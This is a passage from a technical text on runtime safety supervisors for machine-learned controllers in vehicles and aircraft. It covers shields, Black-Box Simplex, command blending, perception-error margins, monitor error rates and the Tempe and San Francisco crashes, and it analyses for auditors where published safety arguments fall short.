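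Designers can also run a reachability calculation while the machine operates. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) did this with one-tenth-scale cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Every 50 milliseconds, their supervisor took the learned controller's command, assumed that the car would hold it for one second, and enclosed the resulting positions in boxes. If a box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, the fallback took over. The calculation had a time limit of 25 milliseconds. It started with ten time steps and kept halving their length to tighten the boxes, as long as it expected to finish another round in time.

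The enclosures are valid for the car model used, but the check shows only that one command is collision-free for one second. It doesn't examine what the fallback could do afterwards, so it doesn't establish that the car is in *R*. Musau and colleagues based the one-second horizon on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. At constant braking, stopping from 3 m/s takes twice as long as from 1.5 m/s, so an auditor would have to question the horizon for a faster car. The prediction also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction. The software ran on ordinary Linux, and the researchers accepted occasional missed deadlines, so the auditor also needs to know what happens to the command when a check is late.

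In tests without the supervisor, a neural network trained to imitate a path-following controller had numerous collisions at speeds above 0.5 m/s, even without obstacles. Of the three controllers tested, one that steers towards the widest gap had the fewest collisions, but the check labelled relatively many of its commands unsafe because it often drove close to walls and other cars. The fallback was also a gap-following controller, and the researchers did not formally verify it. The supervisor could therefore reject a command from the network and hand over to a fallback whose next command would fail the same check.

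### Shields

A shield is a table that lists the allowed actions in each state. Designers compute it by treating safety as a game with finitely many states. The controller chooses an action, then an opponent representing everything outside its control chooses what happens next. The controller wins if the plant never enters an unsafe state.

The algorithm starts with all safe states. It removes any state where every available action could lead to an unsafe or removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The controller can stay safe forever from the remaining states. In each of them, the shield allows only actions that can only lead to remaining states. If the learned controller picks a forbidden action, the shield substitutes an allowed one, so the calculation also supplies the fallback.

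In a small example, one vehicle follows another along a road made of cells, travelling 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the follower can change its speed by at most one and then moves at the new speed. The vehicle in front stays where it is or moves forward one cell. The gap between them must never fall below one cell.

A vehicle at speed 2 with a gap of 1 is safe now, but even if it slows to speed 1, the gap may fall to 0. The first pass removes this state and two others, both at speed 3 with gaps of 1 and 2. The second pass removes speed 3 with a gap of 3, because braking may lead to the state just described. The third pass removes nothing. The resulting shield is:

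| New speed (cells per step) | Smallest gap at which the shield allows it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cell |
| 1 | 2 cells |
| 2 | 4 cells |
| 3 | 7 cells |

Within the finite model, this shield forbids an action only if that action could make a collision unavoidable. For the guarantee to hold on a real road, the designer must round gaps down and round speeds up, so that with 5-metre cells a gap of 9 metres counts as one cell. The model must also include every movement the real vehicles could make.

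The main difficulty is the number of states. With 200 gap values and 50 speeds for each vehicle, the table has 500,000 states. Adding another vehicle with its own gap and speed increases this to 5 billion. Checking a shield is simpler than computing one. The auditor can write a short program that goes through the table once and confirms that every remaining state is safe and has at least one allowed action, and that no allowed action can lead outside the remaining states. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the software that produced the table.

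### Simulating the fallback before accepting a command

Black-Box Simplex, the method of Mehmood and colleagues, avoids computing *G* in advance by always keeping a safe plan in store. In each control cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan that starts with this command.
3. The supervisor simulates the plan. If the machine stays safe for the whole plan, and would stay safe if the last command were repeated forever, the supervisor stores the new plan. Otherwise, or if the simulation takes too long, it keeps the old one.
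4. The supervisor sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and moves on to the next command in the plan.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the stored plan is safe now, the rest of it remains safe after the machine carries out the first command, and any new plan must pass the same check before replacing it. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided that it starts with a safe plan, the simulation model is accurate and the check is correct.

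Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that flew towards each other from evenly spaced points on a circle. An ordinary autopilot replaced the learned controller and steered each aircraft straight across the circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, which gives advice for avoiding one other aircraft. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the collision-avoidance networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
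|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. With 15, the supervisor left a margin of only half a foot. The margin could be this small because the simulated aircraft followed the same equations as the check. Real aircraft would deviate from the prediction, so the supervisor would need a larger margin or a reachability calculation that covers the uncertainty. In a separate example with seven simple robots, such a calculation took about 2 milliseconds.

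Computing time may be a bigger problem for the aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop, so simulating 60 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system made a new decision every two seconds. A late check would not make the aircraft unsafe, because the supervisor would follow the stored plan, but the autopilot's new commands would never take effect. With a separate processor for each aircraft, the same simulation would take about 1.1 seconds.

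The auditor should closely check the argument that a plan stays safe forever. For the aircraft, the supervisor requires that all distances between them have been growing for several seconds and that they have nearly stopped banking. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the distance between them never shrinks once it has started to grow. But the supervisor accepts bank angles of up to 15 degrees, at which an F-16 at the simulated speed still turns by about 0.6 degrees per second. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the final command levels the wings.

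The printed condition for the robots is too weak. It requires only that two robots' straight paths do not cross ahead of them. Two robots approaching each other on parallel lines 1 metre apart satisfy it, but they will pass closer than the required 1.7 metres. This may not have mattered in the experiments, where the fallback moved the robots outwards from the centre of a circle, but it would matter if engineers reused the check elsewhere.

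### When the plant model is wrong

All four methods depend on a model of the plant. On the wet road considered earlier, where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a vehicle needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the designer computed the boundary for a dry road, assuming 6 m/s² of braking, the brakes come on 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 metres before a stationary obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at 14 m/s.

Overestimating the vehicle's braking affects each method differently. A Lyapunov function appears to fall faster than it does, a computed reachable set ends too early, and a shield allows too high a speed. In Black-Box Simplex, the vehicle stops in time in simulation but not on the road. The calculations can all be correct, so an auditor who checks only the mathematics won't find the fault. The auditor has to trace the braking figure to a measurement and find out which road surfaces, tyres and loads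 it covers.

A designer can use the lowest plausible braking figure everywhere, or compute a boundary for each road condition and have the system choose between them while driving. The second option gives the learned controller more freedom, but safety then also depends on recognising the road surface correctly.

Jäger and colleagues took the second approach for the curvature of the path. They divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a recoverable set for each. While the robot drives, the supervisor estimates which ranges it may encounter during a recovery, and accepts a state only if that state belongs to the recoverable set for each of those ranges.

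They conclude that the fallback can then recover even if the curvature changes on the way. This doesn't follow from the calculation as described, because each set covers recovery within a single range of curvature. A robot could start in the sets for both a left-hand and a right-hand bend, follow the left-hand bend to a state outside the right-hand set, and then meet a right-hand bend. None of their 4,000 simulated runs broke the limit, although the curvature changed every 1 to 4 metres. An auditor could ask for a further reachability calculation in which the curvature may change during the recovery.

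Other designers add a margin for errors in the model. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, compute a tube around the path that the fallback would follow. Inside the tube, the fallback reduces the distance *L* to this path at a rate of at least γ*L*. If model errors and disturbances can increase the distance at a rate of at most δ, then *t* seconds after the switch

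*L*(*t*) ≤ *e*<sup>−γ*t*</sup>*L*(0) + (δ/γ)(1 − *e*<sup>−γ*t*</sup>).

At the edge of a tube of radius *r*, the fallback pulls the machine inwards at a rate of γ*r*, so the machine stays in the tube as long as δ ≤ γ*r*. The auditor can compare this limit with the model error measured on the real machine. In the researchers' simulated drone flights, wind gusts exceeded the limit, yet no drone left its tube. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so those flights are test evidence and the proof does not cover them.

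### Blending commands on the X-62A

Some supervisors mix the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Guardrails, and its tests on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In the tests, Guardrails supervised a human pilot whom the researchers had told to try to break the limits.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates its fallback, a level 180-degree turn. Let *h*(*x*) measure how far a state is from breaking a limit, and let *h*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) be zero or positive only in states where the fallback can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. With *x*<sub>F</sub>(*t*; *x*) as the state *t* seconds after the fallback takes over, the remaining margin is

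*H*(*x*) = min{ *h*<sub>b</sub>(*x*<sub>F</sub>(*T*; *x*)), min<sub>0≤*t*≤*T*</sub> *h*(*x*<sub>F</sub>(*t*; *x*)) }.

If *H* is zero or positive, the fallback can still keep the aircraft within its limits. Guardrails then computes a number λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the commands:

λ = *e*<sup>−β max(0, *H*)</sup>,

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

The constant β sets how close to the limit the fallback becomes dominant. With β = 1, λ is 0.05 at *H* = 3, about 0.5 at *H* = 0.7 and 1 at the boundary, *H* = 0. There the aircraft follows only the fallback, which keeps it among the recoverable states. The proof assumes that λ changes continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals, so the designer still needs a margin for what the pilot or network can do between updates.

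In September 2024, the researchers ran fourteen test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, position and the forces on the pilot. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits in all of them. In one scenario, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and then dive past these limits. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot never lost control completely. But when the pilot pushed against a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because λ kept changing.

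The measured force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails only capped the command for this limit, and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way that the simplified model did not predict. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model. The flights are good evidence that the system can withstand a pilot who deliberately issues unsafe commands, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a neural network, which might change its commands much faster.

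Blending makes an audit of discrete modes much less informative. In the mode table for the following vehicle, either the network or the fallback controls the brakes. In Guardrails, the formula never makes λ exactly zero, so both commands always influence the aircraft, if only slightly. No guard switches control from one to the other, so there is no counterpart to the property "if the gap is too small, the next mode is braking". A model checker can still examine how the system turns on and off, but the safety bound depends on the formula for λ, the simulated turn and the model of the aircraft.

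The auditor also has to consider commands that neither controller proposed. If a network steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the fallback steers 20 degrees right, an equal mixture goes straight towards it. As the margin shrinks, λ rises and the fallback takes over, but by then the machine is closer to the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellation among the reasons blended controllers are hard to certify. The auditor should check the scaling of *h* too, because Guardrails uses the smallest of several margins. If one is in feet and another in seconds, the units determine which limit λ responds to.

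### Conservatism and intervention rates

A supervisor that never lets the learned controller act is safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem giving the conditions under which that controller keeps full control. Its commands must always leave the system in a recoverable state, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the check must accept every safe plan. Real systems rarely meet all three conditions, so designers have to measure how much freedom the learned controller still has.

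Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind the one ahead. With the dry-road boundary of 33 metres, the network can drive if the margin for delays is below 7 metres. With the wet-road boundary of 67 metres, the network cannot drive at this speed, and even without a margin for delays, a 40-metre gap would let it drive only below about 15.5 m/s. If the designer uses the wet-road boundary all year, the vehicle is safe, but the network may rarely drive.

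Researchers can measure how conservative *G* is by comparing it with the exact set. Berrueta and colleagues did this for an artificial system with two state variables, simple enough to solve exactly. Their computed set covered 82.9% of the area from which some permitted control could keep the system safe. Such comparisons are rarely possible for real machines, so researchers often measure how late the supervisor intervenes instead. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, the robot was allowed to be up to 1 metre from the path. When the supervisor switched to the fallback, the robot was on average 0.41 metres from the path with only the slower fallback setting available, 0.39 metres with only the faster one, and 0.44 metres with both.

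Berrueta and colleagues also compared their switch with two filters that adjust commands continuously. In 20 simulated flights, a drone had to pass an obstacle of uncertain size. With a filter that blended in the fallback's commands, the drone took 6.7 seconds on average, and its smallest distance from the obstacle was 0.23 metres. With the switch, it took 5.2 seconds, but the smallest distance was 0.15 metres. With the other filter, the drone collided every time, but this was a poor comparison because the researchers had given that filter an obstacle radius of 0.30 metres, while the actual obstacles extended at least 0.66 metres from the centre.

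Published intervention counts come from very different systems:

| Source | Supervised controller | Test | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues | Neural network trained on manual driving | Three runs on an urban track | 3, the longest about 1 second |
| Berrueta and colleagues | Planner following an aggressive racing line | 30 minutes in a full-size racing car in the rain | 8 |
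| Mehmood and colleagues | Conventional planner for 12 simulated robots | One crossing of a circle | 10 |

Intervention counts don't show how conservative a supervisor is. A low count may mean that the controller drives well, or that *G*, the set of states treated as recoverable, is too large and the supervisor misses dangerous states. A high count may mean that the controller drives poorly or that *G* is too small. A supervisor that never gives the learned controller control records no interventions.

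An auditor should ask for the share of time the learned controller was in control and a recording of each intervention. The auditor can then simulate what would have happened if the supervisor had waited one more control cycle. If the fallback could still have recovered in nearly every case, the designer may be able to enlarge *G*. In any case where it could not have recovered, the intervention was necessary and came at most one cycle before recovery became impossible.

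## Checking the signals that trigger a switch

A proof about a supervisor assumes that it compares the true gap with a threshold, but the supervisor on the vehicle has only a measured gap. If the measurement is wrong, the supervisor will switch at the wrong moment even if its modes, guards and margins are correct. The auditor therefore has to find out how wrong each input to a guard can be.

The separation from the learned part breaks most easily at the signals that trigger a switch. The earlier checks let the network's command take any value, and the proof still held. That approach fails when a network estimates the gap, because an estimate that can take any value could always indicate an empty road, and then the guard would never trigger. Machines often depend on trained networks to detect, for example, whether a person is standing in the road, but usually nobody can prove a limit on a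 large network's error.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control with public investigation reports. In all four, the vehicle either failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and then ignored it. The sample is small, and the researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

### Four kinds of input

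| Kind of input | Example in the following vehicle | Typical error | What can limit the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Radar distance | Noise, offset, delay, sensor failure | Data sheet, calibration, a second sensor |
| State estimate | Speed computed from wheel sensors and a motion model | Wrong model, for example when a wheel slips | A calculated bound, if the noise and the model are as assumed |
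| Learned perception | A camera network's report of a car 40 metres ahead | Missed objects, wrong classes, sudden jumps | Test statistics, an independent detector |
| Learned monitor | A score for how unfamiliar the camera image is | Silence when the network fails, alarms when it doesn't | Test statistics |

One supervisor can mix all four. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. One guard trips if the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. Both values come from the network. The navigation system supplies the starting position and the speed, but of the monitor's listed signals, only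 the network's output keeps updating the sideways position. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line, this guard will not trip even if the aircraft is rolling off the runway.

Other guards in the same monitor avoid this weakness. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and its tracking effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. He and Schumann therefore added a guard that permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The guard can't detect an unusual shadow at noon, but an auditor can check it without knowing anything about the network.

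### Tempe, March 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at night with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What perception reported | What the driving logic did |
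|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not on the car's path | Kept driving at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Kept driving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | Kept driving |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Kept driving |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
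| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Declared an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The perception system detected the woman in good time as she walked steadily across the road, but it kept reclassifying her. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, with no record of her movement. It then predicted her path from the new class alone, assuming that unknown objects stand still and that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. It also had no rule for predicting that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk.

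The emergency logic did what its designers intended. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added this wait because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the wait, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, got no alert when the wait began. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

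The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what each part contributed. Within its two limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s. It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. If perception had predicted her path correctly then, ordinary braking would have been enough and the emergency rule would never have applied. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. If Uber had removed the one-second wait but kept both limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 14 or 15 m/s instead of 17. Most of the lost time came from perception and the rule that discarded her earlier positions. A learned signal could trigger that rule, but the rule itself was ordinary code, so an auditor who searched only for named modes would probably have missed it.

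This design relied on a human operator as the fallback, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also criticised Uber for removing an independent safeguard by switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise one braking command over another. In a later test on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either avoided a pedestrian dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

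After the crash, Uber removed the wait, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, moved its radars to another frequency and left the Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's own simulation, which replayed the crash data through newer software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, but that software contained other changes too. Uber also reported that removing the wait did not increase false alarms, but based this only on tests at up to 25 mph.

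### San Francisco, October 2023

In the second case, perception failed only after the collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

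According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car slowed slightly just before it hit the pedestrian, ran over her with a left wheel and stopped. Its collision detection then classified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car's programmed response to a side impact was to clear the road, so it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph, dragging her. Fox Business adds that the car did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

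Two signals could have prompted a different decision. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* quotes Exponent's report on both. Just before impact, most of the pedestrian's body was hidden from the lidar sensors used for collision detection (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), but one raised leg was in view. The car also detected that its wheels were turning at different speeds, but did not identify the cause, which was a wheel spinning against her leg.

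The car followed a reasonable rule, which was to pull over after a side impact, but it relied on a single uncertain classification to choose between pulling over and standing still. One error is far worse than the other: if the car mistakes a side impact for a frontal one, it blocks a lane, but if it mistakes a frontal impact for a side one, it may drive over a person. An auditor would therefore ask for a guard that lets the car pull over only with positive evidence that nobody is under or in front of it, and otherwise keeps it still.

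Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In the recall summary from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise says the fault was that the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed still, and that the updated software would have kept it still in this case.

### Widening the guard by the measurement error

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, state the general form of that remedy. The supervisor keeps a set *C* of all states that the measurements have not ruled out, and permits a command only if it is safe in every one of them:

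permitted commands = ⋂<sub>*x* in *C*</sub> (commands that are safe in state *x*).

If no command passes, the fallback takes over. After the San Francisco collision, *C* would have included a state with a person under the car, and pulling over would have failed the test.

For a guard with numbers, the same rule means assuming the worst values that the measurements allow. Let *d*<sub>m</sub> and *v*<sub>m</sub> be the following vehicle's measured gap and speed. If the true gap may be smaller by up to *e*<sub>d</sub> and the true speed higher by up to *e*<sub>v</sub>, the guard for braking becomes

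*d*<sub>m</sub> − *e*<sub>d</sub> ≤ (*v*<sub>m</sub> + *e*<sub>v</sub>)²/(2*b*) + *m*.

Suppose the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s and the gap reading by 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance. At a measured 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the vehicle may need 42 metres to stop, and the sensor may report a 42-metre gap as 44.2 metres. Leaving *m* aside, the supervisor therefore has to brake at a measured gap of 44.2 metres instead of 40. The age of the reading counts as part of τ, the delay between checks, which *m* already covers.

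Errors are dangerous only when they make the situation look safer than it is, here by making the gap seem longer or the speed seem lower. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the term *cautious monitor* for one that never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same observations. Even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk. In the paper's example of a landing aircraft, it receives only the apparent positions of vehicles on the ground, which may be wrong.

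Statistical error limits need particular care because small chances of error add up across measurements and over time. Wan and colleagues point out that if 13 measurements each have a 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct together only 51% of the time. Repeated checks cause a similar problem. A supervisor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so error limits that hold 99.99% of the time will fail in 3.6 checks per hour on average. Wan and colleagues recommend limits that hold jointly for all measurements and over the whole run.

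A margin cannot protect against every error. If a detector misses the vehicle in front, it reports the gap to the next object or no gap at all. Wan and colleagues prove, in more precise terms, that a switch that sometimes lets the learned controller act cannot guarantee safety if its measurements do not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

### Misses, false alarms and late alarms

When nobody can bound an error, an auditor can still use its frequency. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) summarises a method by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. The method uses the monitor's measured miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the distribution of its delays to calculate a limit on the probability of failure over a given period.

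Suppose a network issues one hazardous command per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of them. As with the shared radar earlier, a common cause such as fog can make the network and monitor fail together, so calculating how often a hazardous command goes undetected requires the monitor's miss rate *given that the network has just made a mistake*.

| Assumption | Share of hazardous commands missed | One gets through every |
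|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 100,000 hours |
| Also, 4% of alarms come too late | About 5% | 20,000 hours |
| A shared cause raises the miss rate to 30% in half of the cases | 15.5% | 6,500 hours |
| A shared cause raises it to 30% in all cases | 30% | 3,300 hours |

The last figure is 30 times worse than the first, although neither the network nor the mode logic has changed. The second row covers late alarms, which count as misses if they arrive after the delay the guard allows for. To estimate the right rate, engineers have to test the monitor on situations in which the network fails, because randomly chosen driving hours contain too few failures.

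Designers often reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation, which is why the runway monitor ignores short interruptions and Uber's system waited one second. A supervisor that requires three consecutive alarms at ten readings a second adds 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 m/s. At Tempe, Uber's car travelled almost 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the wait. An auditor should look for every such delay and check that the proof includes it.

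A monitor that checks commands one at a time also gives hazardous commands repeated chances to get through, because a modern learned controller may propose another command after each rejection. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of hazardous commands. If its errors are independent and every proposal is hazardous, it accepts at least one of ten proposals with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. With 50 proposals, the probability is 92%. To prevent this, they compute the whole set of permitted commands from the measured state before examining any proposal, so the number of attempts makes no difference.

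### Perception Simplex

Another way to deal with missed objects is to put a simpler detector beside the learned one, as Simplex puts a simple controller beside a complex one. In Perception Simplex, the ordinary driving software uses neural networks to recognise objects, and a second program only checks whether something solid is in the way. If the second program finds an obstacle that the networks have missed and that the car could hit before stopping, it applies the brakes.

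The second program uses lidar and geometry. For each direction, it goes through the laser points from the lowest beam upwards and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road, the slope stays close to zero. Where it changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks an obstacle. Because the rule is so simple, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it finds. An obstacle at distance *x* is certain to be detected if its height *y* satisfies

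*y* ≥ *kx* + *c*,

where *k* and *c* depend on the sensor and its mounting. The program does not classify anything, so it could not lose a pedestrian by changing her class.

The detection distance sets a speed limit. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *a* the braking and *L* the computing delay, the car must satisfy *D* ≥ *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*), which gives

*v*<sub>max</sub> = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

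For their simulation, with obstacles 0.75 metres high, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (about 40 mph). That limit implies that *D* is only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 metres. An auditor should also question the delay and braking values, because the limit falls to 16.3 m/s with a total delay of 0.2 seconds, and to about 11 m/s on a wet road with braking of 3 m/s².

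The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of them. The researchers checked the remaining 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the program had split into several parts. They found no obstacle that the detector had missed.

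The same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames, so the 7,565 cases are not independent. If they were, the true miss rate would be below 0.04% with 95% confidence. If only the 16 scenes count as independent, the result is compatible with a miss in up to 17% of scenes. The proof is therefore better evidence than the test, as long as its conditions hold. Among other things, the obstacles must be stationary or moving away and must reflect enough laser light. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

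They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. When they hid that vehicle from the networks and the car started below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately. Above the limit, the car collided more often than one that braked immediately. This guarantee would not have covered the Tempe crash, since the pedestrian was moving and the car was travelling at almost 20 m/s.

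### Letting the safety layer use a learned signal

Perception Simplex often brakes for harmless obstacles because it doesn't determine which lane they are in. Synergistic Simplex (2026) takes the lane boundaries from the learned part. The simple detector still finds the obstacles, but the car brakes only for those in its own lane. For an obstacle in an adjacent lane, the car just releases the throttle.

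Bansal and colleagues derive a condition under which the safety layer may use a learned output. In a graph of the dependencies between functions, no path in either direction may connect that output with the function under supervision, here obstacle detection. The safety layer therefore can't use anything that obstacle detection depends on, since one fault could then disable both. Under this condition, a fault in obstacle detection alone still can't cause a collision.

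The simulations used ten runs per setting:

| Test | Networks alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The architecture can also report the missed obstacle back to the planner so that the planner can find a route around it. In a separate simulation with this feedback, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

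The gain in completed routes is clear, but its price depends on what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a lane fault by itself makes the car act unsafely, *f*<sub>2</sub> the same for an obstacle fault, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both functions fail, the probability of unsafe behaviour is *f*<sub>1</sub> with Perception Simplex and

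*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub>

with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal. With made-up values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, however, it goes from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% for the networks alone.

Joint failures of lane and obstacle detection may not be rare. In the experiments, one end-to-end network produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends on the other, so they pass the graph test, but glare or an unfamiliar road could spoil both. The experiments assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they did not test the one new risk the design introduces. An auditor would want to see the same scenarios run with shifted or missing lane boundaries.

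### Learned monitors

Some supervisors use a second trained component to monitor the learned controller. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data. Another type predicts whether the current task is about to fail. Both can react to problems that nobody listed in advance, but their error rates on the machine may differ from those measured in testing.

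*RESCUE* (2026) provides evidence on the second type by evaluating monitors for robots whose controllers turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. One learned monitor was good at ranking failures above successes. Its designers had set the alarm threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate in the evaluation was 26.5%. Another monitor compared several actions sampled from the same controller and raised an alarm when they disagreed. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, but a low rate is of little use if the alarms come at the wrong time, and the paper estimates that acting on them was worse than ignoring them.

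A third result concerns the AUROC, a common score for monitors. It is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress scored 0.979. But all 262 failures in the data were runs that reached the 220-step time limit, so a monitor could score well by recognising long runs. After a correction for run length, the score fell to 0.637. An auditor who is given a high AUROC should ask how the failures in the test data differ from the successes, and how well the monitor would have performed early enough in a run for the fallback to act.

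Auditors can get stronger evidence about small learned monitors. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks a learned monitor against a probabilistic model of a system whose true state the monitor can't see. For every sequence of observations up to a chosen length, the check establishes whether the monitor misses a risk above a set threshold or raises an alarm for a safe sequence. The result depends on the accuracy of the model, which would have to describe how the sensors fail.

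An auditor can also limit the damage by checking what a learned monitor is allowed to do. If it can only add reasons for switching to the fallback, its misses leave the other guards intact, and its false alarms reduce availability but cause harm only where the fallback itself is risky. But if a high confidence score can waive a guard, a single wrongly high score can remove the protection. Wan and colleagues treat such a waiver as a bypass, because a faulty controller could report full confidence every time.

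## Switching back, rapid switching and conflicting monitors

After a false alarm, a supervisor should give control back to the learned controller. This creates a loop in the mode logic, from network to fallback and back, which can fail even if each controller and guard is sound. An auditor who has checked them only separately has not checked the loop. Similar problems arise when two monitors protect different limits, or when hundreds of vehicles rely on the same control room.

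### The extra obligation for returning control

NASA's basic proof rule sets no limit on how long the fallback runs. For a supervisor that returns control, Slagel and colleagues add a condition *N*, which must hold at a check for the fallback to continue. The whole system becomes

((?*M*; *m*<sub>τ,M</sub>(α)) ∪ (?¬*M*; *m*<sub>τ,N</sub>(β)))<sup>∗</sup>,

and the designer has to prove one more obligation:

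¬*N* ⊢ *M*.

Whenever the fallback has to stop, the supervisor must permit the learned controller to start. Otherwise, the machine could reach a state in which neither controller may act. In the model, time can't advance from such a state, so a proof about all runs doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The real machine would keep moving under the last command its software sent.

In the following vehicle, control returns when *v* = 0 and *d* ≥ *r*, and the guard permits a stationary vehicle to drive if *d* > *m*. So the obligation reduces to *r* > *m*, which the design satisfies. In the example of the drone meeting another aircraft head-on, the fallback continues until the other aircraft is more than *D* behind, and *M* permits the network to fly in exactly that situation.

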